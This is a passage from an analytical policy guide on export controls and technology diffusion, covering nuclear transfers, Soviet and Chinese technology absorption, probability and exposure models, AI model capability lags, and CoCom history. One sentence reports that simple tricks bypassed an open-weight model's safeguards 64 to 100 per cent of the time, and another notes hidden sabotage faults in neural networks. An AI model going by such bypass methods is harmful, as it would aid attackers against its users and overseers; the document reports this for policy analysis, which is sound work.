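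Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons but went no further, apparently because their motive was weak. Weak motive is the least dependable barrier, because a government can change its mind much faster than it can train engineers. If nothing else is holding a recipient back, the official should ask what might strengthen its motive, such as the loss of an ally's protection.

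### The nuclear record

Kroenig's dataset of enrichment and reprocessing transfers offers a rough check on these arguments. Montgomery's classification of the twelve recipients, and of five states that built weapons without such a transfer, is as follows:

| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Received the technology and built weapons | China, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Adopted the technology but had no successful weapons programme | Algeria, Brazil, Iran, Japan, Taiwan |
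| Received the technology but never properly adopted it | Egypt, Iraq, Libya |
| Built weapons without such a transfer | France, India, South Africa, Soviet Union, United States |

Nine of the twelve recipients adopted the technology (0.75), and four of those nine built weapons (0.44). Adoption was the easier step, which is a little surprising given how much of the literature is about the difficulty of adoption. Five of the eight states that did not build weapons had adopted the technology, and some of those five probably did not want a bomb.

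These rates are only a starting point for other cases. Twelve is a small sample, and the recipients were not typical countries, since each had sought the technology and found a willing supplier. The dataset also leaves out other forms of help, such as the reactor North Korea supplied to Syria.

When a recipient succeeded, the transfer was not always the cause. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuge technology from Khan's network did not noticeably speed it up. The plans Khan stole slowed Pakistan down. They were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the original designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. The five states in the last row show that a country with enough scientists and determination may not need the transfer.

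### Soviet and Chinese absorption

During the Cold War the Soviet Union acquired a lot of Western technology, much of it through smuggling and espionage, but used it poorly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes this mainly to the Soviet economic system. Planners judged factory managers by whether they met their production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put the quotas at risk. Suppliers in different industries had few direct links, so managers who wanted to innovate had trouble getting parts. In one case Soviet managers made British exporters of chemical equipment write more detailed instructions, changing "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology.

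The Soviet failure was worse in civilian industry than in the armed forces, which had priority for money and talented scientists. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, and the CIA found that it was catching up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. A favoured military programme may therefore succeed even in a country with a weak economy.

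China is much better at absorbing technology. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes the Chinese military's approach as "absorptive", meaning it spends most of its technical effort on adopting and integrating inventions from elsewhere. Chinese companies face foreign competition and have a huge home market. They used Australian expertise and Californian venture capital to build a solar industry that now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports. China also supplies 80 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. The telecoms company Huawei built its mobile network stations with older chips after the United States cut it off from advanced ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled leading American models, despite training it on fewer and less advanced chips.

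A recipient that succeeds with batteries may still fail with weapons. Gilli and Gilli argue that the skills and equipment for making advanced weapons have become too specialised for civilian industry to supply. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce could deliver a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, but a modern carmaker could not do the same with a fighter engine. Their argument is strongest for equipment with no civilian equivalent, and China's long struggle to develop engines for the J-20 fighter supports it.

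It is much weaker where a military can use ordinary commercial parts. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He said that reliable drones were hard to develop, and that existing ones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. Since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have built vast numbers of cheap drones from commercial parts, and have replaced the many they lost to jamming. Showing that a recipient cannot match the best version of a technology is not enough if a crude version would serve its purpose.

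### Which findings carry over to digital goods

Someone who steals a computer program, or the trained parameters of an AI model, has the finished product and only needs to run it. The tacit knowledge that went into making it therefore matters much less than it does for a jet engine, which a thief with the blueprints would still have to make.

However, not all software transfers this easily. Software is among the hardest parts of a modern fighter to develop, but a perfect copy of the F-22's software would be of little direct use in a J-20, because engineers wrote it for a different aircraft. A program that runs on standard computers needs hardly any adaptation. An AI model that needs thousands of advanced chips to serve many users falls between these two cases. So the official should ask what equipment the software depends on and whether the recipient has it.

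Tacit knowledge still matters for improving a program. A recipient that copies a finished product without learning how to develop it will depend on further thefts or releases to keep up, much as Soviet factories depended on Western equipment. This dependence reduces the danger somewhat when the feared harm comes from the recipient gaining on its rivals, but not when the copied product could do the harm regardless of what rivals have.

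Most of the barriers to turning a technology into military power still apply to AI. An army that installs an AI system for choosing targets still needs sensors to supply it with data, links to its weapons and officers who will act on the results. Sabotage also remains possible, since hidden faults in a large neural network are difficult to find. But soldiers can experiment with software even more easily than with GPS receivers, so changes that start in the lower ranks may come quickly.

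Gilli and Gilli expected AI to complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design without replacing them. AI systems can now write and test substantial programs on their own, so a recipient with access to them may need fewer experienced programmers than it would have in 2019. It would still need wind tunnels, precision machine tools and test pilots to build a fighter.

The evidence from weapons gives good reason to expect delay when a digital technology has to become part of a complex military system, but much less reason when the software does the harm by itself, as a hacking tool might.

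### Putting figures on the chain

An official can combine these judgements by giving each step a probability. Suppose a rival wants a certain technology, and the official considers what might happen over the next ten years if there is no restriction. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The rival obtains the technology | 0.8 | 0.8 |
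| It adopts the technology | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| It transforms its forces | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| The net effect is destabilising | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The resulting probability is only 0.04, even though the rival will probably obtain the technology. The later comparison with the cost of a restriction uses this figure.

The official must estimate each probability in the middle column on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. If the official asks a colleague how likely the rival is to adopt the technology, the colleague may answer 0.32, having already allowed for the chance that the rival never obtains it. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.8 would count that chance twice. An official who made this mistake at every step would multiply the figures in the right-hand column and get about 0.0008, roughly fifty times too low.

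A subtler mistake is to use average figures when the same cause affects several steps. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. If determined, it has a 0.7 chance of adopting the technology and then a 0.45 chance of transforming its forces. If half-hearted, the chances are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are 0.4 and 0.25, as in the table. But a rival that has adopted the technology is probably determined, so the chance of transformation after adoption is 0.4 rather than 0.25. This raises the final result from 0.04 to 0.064.

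Long chains also make it easy to underestimate risk. Dividing a step into smaller ones can lower the estimate, because few analysts will call a step certain even when it nearly is. Six extra steps at 0.9 each would cut the estimate almost in half. An official should add a step only if it could realistically fail on its own, and should remove any step the harm does not require, such as transforming an army when the recipient is a small group planning a mass attack.

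A chain also describes only one way for things to go wrong. In the example, there is a 0.72 chance that the rival obtains the technology without transforming its forces. Its neighbours might still become alarmed and start an arms race. Even a 0.05 chance of this in that case would add 0.036 to the total, nearly doubling it.

The number of recipients matters too. If ten countries could each obtain the technology, and each independently had a 0.04 chance of causing instability, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three.

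## Estimating the time lag and what extra delay is worth

An official needs to estimate when a rival would adopt a technology as well as how likely it is to do so. Two rivals may be equally likely to adopt it within ten years, but one that would succeed in year two poses a very different problem from one that would succeed in year nine. The official also has to separate the lag that would exist without a restriction from the delay that a restriction would add.

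### Lag and added delay

The time lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and the date a given recipient has it in working form. The capability may appear long after the invention behind it. Montgomery notes that the first machine-learning program dates from 1952 and that 3D printing has been in use since the 1980s, but a rival's lag in drone guidance should be counted from when that capability first appeared, not from 1952.

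The benefit of a restriction is only the delay it adds. If a rival would need eight years to acquire the technology without the restriction and ten with it, the restriction gains two years, even if its supporters correctly say that the rival took ten.

To estimate the added delay, the official needs to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If China could have tested its first bomb at about the same time without Soviet help, a perfect embargo on that help would have delayed the test very little. Whether it could have is hard to check, because China changed its plans once it had the help.

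A restriction delays a programme only if it makes the restricted item arrive after everything else the programme needs. Suppose a missile programme needs an industrial printer, which it could buy within a year, and engineers, who need four years to train but can do so without the printer. A licence rule that keeps the printer away until year three adds no delay, while one that keeps it away until year six adds two years. Similarly, Soviet spies probably didn't speed up their country's bomb project, because it still had to wait for uranium.

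Historical figures for lags rarely isolate the delay that restrictions added. North Korea's nuclear programme took 20 to 25 years in total, but a poor country would have spent many of those years training physicists and building reactors even without restrictions.

The best-known Cold War estimate has the same problem. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of about two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. His estimate doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the Soviet economy's difficulty in using what it obtained, and he was judging his own programme. Soon afterwards the CIA blamed weak enforcement for the unexpectedly fast Soviet progress with integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet acquisition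 of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Officials should therefore treat five years as the most the controls could have added, not as a typical result.

### How far AI models trail the frontier

Lags between AI models are easier to measure, because evaluators can run old and new models on the same tests. They look for an older leading model that performs about as well as the new one, and count the months between the two releases. Most studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the results also roughly indicate China's lag.

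CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with a method borrowed from school examinations. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then compared DeepSeek's ability with those of earlier American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach for the Beijing company's model.

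*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures only hacking ability. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. It also has a separate index for hacking, whose latest result appears in *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

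| Date in 2026 | Evaluator | Models and ability tested | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January, general | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
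| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is unclear. UK AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In a comparison by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14.

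The estimated lag depends heavily on which tests are used. V4 Pro performed about as well as American models two months older on the tests DeepSeek reported, but eight months older on CAISI's tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers may end up in its training data, so officials have good reason to trust private tests more when the two disagree.

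The test used to estimate the lag should also match the feared harm. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of web programming. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. An official worried about cyberattacks could have wrongly concluded from the Axios headline that the lag had vanished.

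These figures measure the whole lag, not the delay that American restrictions have added. Chinese developers have much less computing power, or compute, than their American competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That difference is probably due partly to chip controls and partly to money. The controls cannot have added more than the whole measured lag, at most about eight months in 2026, unless Chinese developers would have been ahead without the controls.

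### What the time is worth

For relative harms, which depend on who is ahead, the main benefit of a lag is that the copy may be obsolete when it arrives, a point Montgomery stresses. This holds only as long as the inventor keeps improving. The United States, for example, has stopped building F-22s, and China's J-20s now far outnumber them.

The recipient's other rivals also have time to adapt. A neighbour that expects to face guided drones in three years can buy jammers, disperse its aircraft and retrain its crews. If these measures make the drones less useful, the neighbour may not need an equivalent weapon.

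For an absolute harm, one that an outdated capability can still cause, the value of a lag depends on how defenders use it. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI models from terrorists by controlling chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that the danger is real and that even one attack could be catastrophic, but she disagrees that governments could keep the capability from terrorists indefinitely.

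Toner's argument depends on the difference between building the best AI model and reaching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so a government that only wants to watch the leading developers can concentrate on a few huge computing centres. But helping a novice engineer smallpox requires a fixed level of ability, and once one developer has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

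Costs have fallen about as fast as her argument requires. She wrote that a task often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that this takes a year or less for frontier performance in general. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on individual hacking skills. On tasks that both models always solved, the older model cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. These figures exclude the cost of training, but an attacker who can download a model doesn't need to train one.

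*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given standard. The performance effect is that each actor can train a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and may stay ahead even while older capabilities spread. Pilz and his co-authors want these developers to test their models for dangers and share what they find, so that governments can build defences before the capability is widely available.

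Falling costs also limit how much delay a restriction can add. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model to a certain standard costs $90 million today and that the cost falls to a third each year. A group with $10 million can afford it in two years. If a restriction triples the group's costs, it has to wait three years, and if the restriction multiplies them by nine, it has to wait four. In general, when costs fall by a factor of r each year and the restriction multiplies them by m, the added delay is

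D = ln m / ln r

At the same invented rate, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would produce a lag of about two years. Chinese developers trail by much less, perhaps because costs are falling faster than the invented rate or because the developers are learning from American models. Total spending is also a crude measure, since it includes the cost of serving customers.

Toner favours modest delays, such as keeping a new frontier model private for some months, provided that governments use the time. For cyberattacks, she suggests warning and retraining the operators of critical infrastructure, and building the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches.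 She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because earlier warnings give defenders more time without any restrictions.

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write sophisticated software attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, about five months after the announcement, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

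Fasano and his co-authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and made the decision they are defending. Epoch AI's October measurement puts GLM-5.3 level with the best models from shortly before Mythos Preview, so the two models may be less alike than Anthropic's account suggests. Even so, the defenders' head start was probably well under a year.

### A model of exposure

The exposure period is the time during which a recipient has a harmful capability and no adequate countermeasure exists. Count the years from the capability's first appearance. Let K be the year in which the countermeasure arrives, L the year in which the recipient would have the capability without a restriction, and D the number of years that the restriction adds. Then:

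exposure without the restriction = max(0, K − L)

exposure with the restriction = max(0, K − L − D)

Suppose L and D are both 2. If the countermeasure arrives in year 12, the restriction cuts the exposure from ten years to eight, or by one fifth. If it arrives in year 6, the restriction cuts the exposure from four years to two, or by half. If it arrives in year 6 but the recipient would not have the capability until year 7, there is no exposure to avert.

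The restriction averts two years of exposure in each of the first two cases, although these are very different shares of the total exposure. For a harm that recurs, such as theft through hacking, the number of years is the more useful figure. For a single catastrophe, the official can convert years into a probability. If each year of exposure carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the restriction lowers the total chance from 40 to 34 per cent when K is 12, and from 19 to 10 per cent when K is 6, so averting the same two years reduces the risk somewhat more when a countermeasure is near.

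Nobody will know K exactly, so the official should average the years of exposure across the possible values of K before working out the share that the restriction averts. If years 6 and 12 seem equally likely, the restriction cuts the expected exposure from seven years to five, or by 29 per cent. Averaging the shares for the two cases, a half and a fifth, would overstate the reduction at 35 per cent.

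K should be the date when people are actually using the countermeasure. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An official who set K at the date of publication would have counted users as safe before they had the fixes, when attacking them had just become cheap.

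The formula also assumes that K stays the same when the restriction changes L, but K may change too. If a government starts work on a defence only after the recipient has the capability, and the work takes four years, the exposure will be four years however long the restriction lasts. A restriction can also slow the defence by keeping the technology from friendly firms that would have helped develop it. In the example with K at 12, if the restriction delays the countermeasure by a year, it averts one year of exposure instead of two.

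A government that brings the countermeasure forward from year 12 to year 10 gains as much as it would from a two-year restriction. The countermeasure also protects against recipients that no export control would reach. Before choosing a restriction, an official should find out what the same money and effort would achieve if spent on defence.

### Where a lag gives false comfort

Sometimes no countermeasure comes. North Korea's neighbours, for example, have no complete defence against even an old nuclear weapon. In the model, K never arrives, so the exposure has no end. A restriction can still help by postponing the exposure, but the official should not describe the delay as time to prepare unless somebody can say what the preparation would be.

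AI defences could also come too late. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators find it too hard to change their practices. Some hope that defenders can always use a better model than attackers have, though a hospital with the best model would still have to replace its old software. Toner thinks this approach will work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of adaptation.

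The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as a competitor one year behind. If it doubles every six months, the leader is four times as capable as that competitor. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind the frontier. He remarked that this was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now".

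A lead in an enabling technology is more likely to compound because the technology speeds up further innovation, though researchers dispute how much AI will speed up innovation by improving AI. A restricting country that is ahead may therefore gain more from a short delay than the number of months suggests. But if the rival takes the lead, the compounding works against the restricting country. A recipient may also use a slightly old version of an enabling technology to invent something new, so even an obsolete copy can do damage.

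Theft can remove a lag that took years to build. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means training one model on the answers of another, which shortens but does not eliminate the follower's work. Someone who stole a model's parameters could have its capabilities within days.

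The exposure model can include the risk of theft. Suppose K is 12, L is 2 and D is 2, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the recipient steals the technology as soon as it appears, whatever the export rules. The expected exposure is then 10.6 years without the restriction and 9.2 with it, so the restriction averts 13 per cent of the exposure, compared with 20 per cent if there were no risk of theft. Better security at the laboratory might avert more than a stricter licence rule.

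A technology can also cause instability before the recipient has it. *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models how states behave when they expect a new weapon to shift the balance of power. A state that already has the weapon may attack to stop a rival from getting it, and an attack is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. When neither side has the weapon, war is more likely if one side would gain much more from it than the other, and if both expect to fight anyway once one of them gets it. The paper's historical examples include the Musket Wars in New Zealand, the end of the American nuclear monopoly and the Six-Day War of 1967.

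A crude calculation shows why the likelihood of the shift matters. Suppose a state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, but would have only a 0.4 chance once its rival had the weapon. The prize is worth 100 and fighting costs 20. If the rival is certain to get the weapon, the state's expected loss from waiting is 30, which is more than the cost of fighting, so attacking now looks better. If the rival has only an even chance of getting it, the expected loss is 15, and waiting looks better.

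A restriction can reduce a state's temptation to attack its rival if it makes the rival less likely ever to get the weapon. But a restriction that only delays the shift in power from year four to year six leaves that shift as large and as likely as before, and gives the state two more years to strike.

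## Judging whether a restriction would hold, and in what form

A sales ban does not always keep an item from the buyer. Before working out what a restriction would cost, an official should estimate how long it would delay the buyer. Montgomery's three questions are a good start: whether the buyer could get the item another way, whether the restriction would draw attention to the item's value, and whether continued sales would bring benefits.

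### Other sellers and other routes

A recipient that loses one route to a technology will take the next quickest. The delay a restriction adds is therefore the gap between the quickest route before it and the quickest route left afterwards. Suppose a rival wants a machine that it could buy from an American firm within one year, buy from a Swiss firm within two, smuggle within three or build for itself within six. An American ban adds only one year. If Switzerland joins the ban, the delay rises to two years. If customs officers also stop the smugglers, it rises to five, or to three if the ban prompts the rival to start a crash programme that succeeds in year four.

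Buyers switch in this way. Chinese investment in American companies fell sharply in 2018, after the United States tightened its rules on foreign investment. According to Montgomery, Chinese investment in Europe stayed fairly stable that year, and investment in Canada rose steeply.

Foreign availability is the extent to which buyers can get a restricted item from suppliers outside the restriction. A University of Maryland study by Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, traces how the idea entered American law. From 1969, officials had to consider whether enough comparable items were available abroad to make a restriction ineffective. The president could still restrict the item but had to tell Congress why. In 1988 Congress ruled out national security controls on items if other countries had comparable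 products.

A foreign machine with half the accuracy may be useless for the purpose the official fears, and therefore not "comparable". A smuggler who can deliver ten units a year is not a "sufficient" source for a programme that needs a thousand, although smugglers have moved some goods, including AI chips, in far larger numbers. Availability also changes over time. The United States was the only source of many militarily significant goods in 1949, but by the 1960s its allies were making many of them too.

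In 1991, the National Academy of Sciences proposed a broader test, which it called controllability. Besides foreign availability, the test covered the number of suppliers and buyers, whether other suppliers would enforce the same rule, whether anyone could trace the item or easily hide it, whether it was a mass-produced commodity, and whether it was hardware or software.

Restrictions hold best at a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain that few suppliers control and the recipient cannot work around. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, argues for looking for chokepoints in production. He would restrict chipmaking equipment but allow the sale of chips, because manufacturers make billions of them and buyers can often make do with older ones.

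Governments can be wrong about chokepoints. After the Second World War, American leaders believed they could corner the world's uranium and that Soviet engineers were too backward to build a bomb soon. They kept their nuclear secrets even from Britain and Canada, which had helped with the wartime project. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

A recipient may also find a way to do without the item. Western governments tried to keep advanced computers out of Soviet missiles, but Soviet engineers designed a guidance system for submarine-launched missiles that needed less computing power than the American equivalent. The official should ask what the recipient is trying to achieve and whether that requires the restricted item.

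### Signals and leverage

A rival can learn from a restriction which technology to invest in. Gallagher and colleagues say that American limits on space technology led India to build what is now a strong aerospace industry. China invested heavily in satellites after the Reagan administration refused to help it build them. Both countries already wanted to be in space, so neither case proves that the refusal was decisive. A rival learns the most from a restriction when it has not yet noticed the technology, and little when its spies are already trying to steal it.

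Montgomery mentions that continued sales may benefit the seller by making the recipient dependent, giving the seller a chance to monitor, discouraging the recipient from inventing its own version, and creating openings for sabotage. The US National Security Council used some of this reasoning in 1955, when it supported helping other countries build civilian reactors. It expected the United States to gain insight into their nuclear activities and influence over their policies.

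India showed the danger of supplying dual-use technology in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device after receiving foreign help for civilian purposes. Seeing what a recipient is doing is useful only if the supplier would recognise a military programme and act on it. A supplier has leverage only if it is prepared to stop selling and the recipient could not quickly find another source.

### Five technologies on a grid

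Gallagher and colleagues turned these concerns into a method and tried it on five technologies. They ask whether a restriction is feasible, meaning it has a reasonable chance of preventing misuse without serious practical problems. They also ask whether it is desirable, meaning it would reduce security risks without unnecessary harm to other interests. They use seven considerations to make these two judgements.

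Three of these bear mainly on feasibility:

- **What the technology is made of.** Officials can stop hardware at a border, but efforts to deny access to something that is almost entirely software are likely to fail.
- **How it is made.** Rare test facilities, expensive equipment and tacit knowledge all keep the number of suppliers small.
- **How far it has developed and spread.** Early restrictions are easier to enforce but harder to agree on.

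The other four bear mainly on desirability:

- **Civilian and military uses.** A large civilian market gives companies more to lose and makes them more likely to resist.
- **The kind of disruption.** A technology might make a first strike more tempting, or it might make arms control easier to verify.
- **The people who have a stake in it.** Governments, companies and scientists may all have to cooperate, and their power and interests differ.
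- **Scientific promise.** Knowing what is possible now, and what theory allows eventually, helps officials resist hype.

The five technologies came from a list of fourteen categories that the US Commerce Department published in 2018 as candidates for new controls. *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) explains that officials normally start with a weapon and then list the parts and technologies it needs. The 2018 list instead started with fields such as robotics and biotechnology, and most commenters said specific controls would be impractical.

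The study placed each technology on a grid, considering only restrictions that deny access:

| Technology | Feasible? | Desirable? |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning, navigation and timing | Yes, for the newest parts and for a limited time | No |
| Quantum computing | Yes, for a limited time | No |
| Quantum sensing | Yes, for a limited time | No |
| Computer vision | No | Yes |
| Hypersonics | Yes, against countries that do not yet have them | Yes, for non-proliferation |

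Positioning, navigation and timing technology includes GPS and similar systems. Ordinary receivers are widely sold, so only new components, such as sensors that use very cold atoms, could still be restricted. Organisations in the United States, China and Europe work on these components and often collaborate, so a restriction would probably need China's cooperation. Carmakers and aerospace firms also want the improvements these components would bring.

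Quantum computers use quantum effects to perform certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. Because they are very hard to build, the United States, Canada and China had a considerable lead, and owners usually sell remote access instead of the machine. A government could therefore restrict their use through the companies that provide access. The main military fear is that they could break today's encryption, but new encryption standards were already on the way, and the commercial promise was large.

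Quantum sensors measure things such as acceleration, gravity and time very precisely. The United States had a lead in these sensors, and some of them need special materials, but it was unclear how much better than existing devices they would be in military use. Firms that make quantum computers might also object to a restriction, because some of those computers contain quantum sensors.

Some companies wanted restrictions on computer vision (software and hardware for analysing images) because they worried about privacy and surveillance, but good products were already available around the world and needed little modification for new uses. Gallagher and colleagues thought that limits on data, or agreements on how customers could use the technology, would probably be more cost-effective than trying to deny access.

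Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. They need unusual materials and rare test facilities, and have few plausible civilian uses. But the United States, Russia and China were already far ahead of everyone else, so it was too late to deny the weapons to Russia or China. A restriction made sense only to stop more countries from getting them. Even then, all three suppliers would have to cooperate, and they disagreed about which countries were dangerous. The United States was working on hypersonics with Australia, and Russia with India.

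The study takes the view of an American security official, and acknowledges that many of these placements rest on judgement and that other people might place the technologies differently. The desirability scale also combines whether a technology is dangerous with whether enough people would support restricting it, and an official should consider these questions separately. Computer vision rates well on that scale partly because companies asked for controls, which is little evidence of how much military harm it could do.

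Some placements have become outdated since June 2023. The American government soon took a different view of quantum technology. It announced limits on investment in China's quantum industry in August 2023, and the September 2024 export rule that covered metal printers also covered quantum computers and their components. However, the first finished standards for encryption that should resist quantum computers came out in August 2024, and this encryption will reduce the danger once people install it. North Korea and India have tested missiles that they describe as hypersonic, so a non-proliferation policy now has fewer countries left to stop.

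Gallagher and colleagues wrote that the most powerful stakeholders would consider restrictions on artificial intelligence neither feasible nor desirable, though AI was not among the five case studies. That was already doubtful in 2023, because the United States had begun restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022. AI as a whole may be impossible to restrict, but some of the hardware it depends on has very few suppliers.

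### CoCom as a long-run test

CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994, shows what happens when governments try to deny a rival a wide range of technologies for decades. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of military, nuclear and dual-use items that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. A related committee dealt with China. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Each member could veto additions to the lists, and each enforced the lists on its own firms. Members could ask for an exception if they showed that an item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use.

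At first the United States had a strong position because its allies needed its technology and money, and a 1951 law allowed it to withhold Marshall Plan aid from countries that ignored the controls. The Korean War also persuaded CoCom members that the Soviet Union might be preparing for a general war. Once that fear eased, western European governments became more interested in trade, and CoCom shortened its lists three times between 1954 and 1958. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it concentrated on goods of military significance.

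Relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, and members began asking for thousands of exceptions a year. American firms received exceptions for $18.6 million of computer exports in the first half of 1970, compared with $1.5 million in all of 1969. The Nixon administration also let the company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the sales probably improved Soviet missile guidance. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Gallagher and colleagues cite, found that Western analysts had exaggerated how much ball-bearing problems held the Soviets back.

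The worst known breach of CoCom's rules was Toshiba and Kongsberg's sale of the milling machines for quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment against the rules. The French excuse was that their machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". A firm that obeys a restriction while its competitors break it loses the sale without keeping the technology from the buyer, so an unpunished breach encourages others. State ownership did not prevent the breach either, since Kongsberg belonged to the Norwegian government.

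### Why the list grew

In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy recommended that the United States place fewer restrictions on products that foreign suppliers also sold, and tighter ones on the most critical know-how. A rival that learns to design and manufacture computers can make as many as it likes and then improve them, which it can't do just by buying one. The task force did not trust CoCom to protect critical know-how. The Bucy Report also advised giving countries outside CoCom only the technology that the United States would be willing to give communist countries directly.

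The argument was sound, and it fits the evidence that tacit knowledge is harder to obtain than equipment. But know-how is harder to define than a product, and the same manufacturing skills serve civilian and military customers. The report even argued for restricting some commercial computers because their widespread use would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology. When the Carter administration asked agencies to list the critical technologies, the agencies included whatever they thought might have military value, with little regard for whether anyone could control it. The Defense Department's list covered fifteen broad areas. A reform meant to simplify the rules instead added controls on technology to the existing ones on products.

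Foreign policy and domestic politics lengthened the list further. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for its treatment of dissidents, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Members of Congress publicised cases in which trade seemed to have helped the Soviet military, such as army trucks in Afghanistan built at a plant with Western equipment. Officials could expect more blame for approving a dangerous sale than for blocking a harmless one. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that, as *The Economist* observed, people could buy "at a thousand different places".

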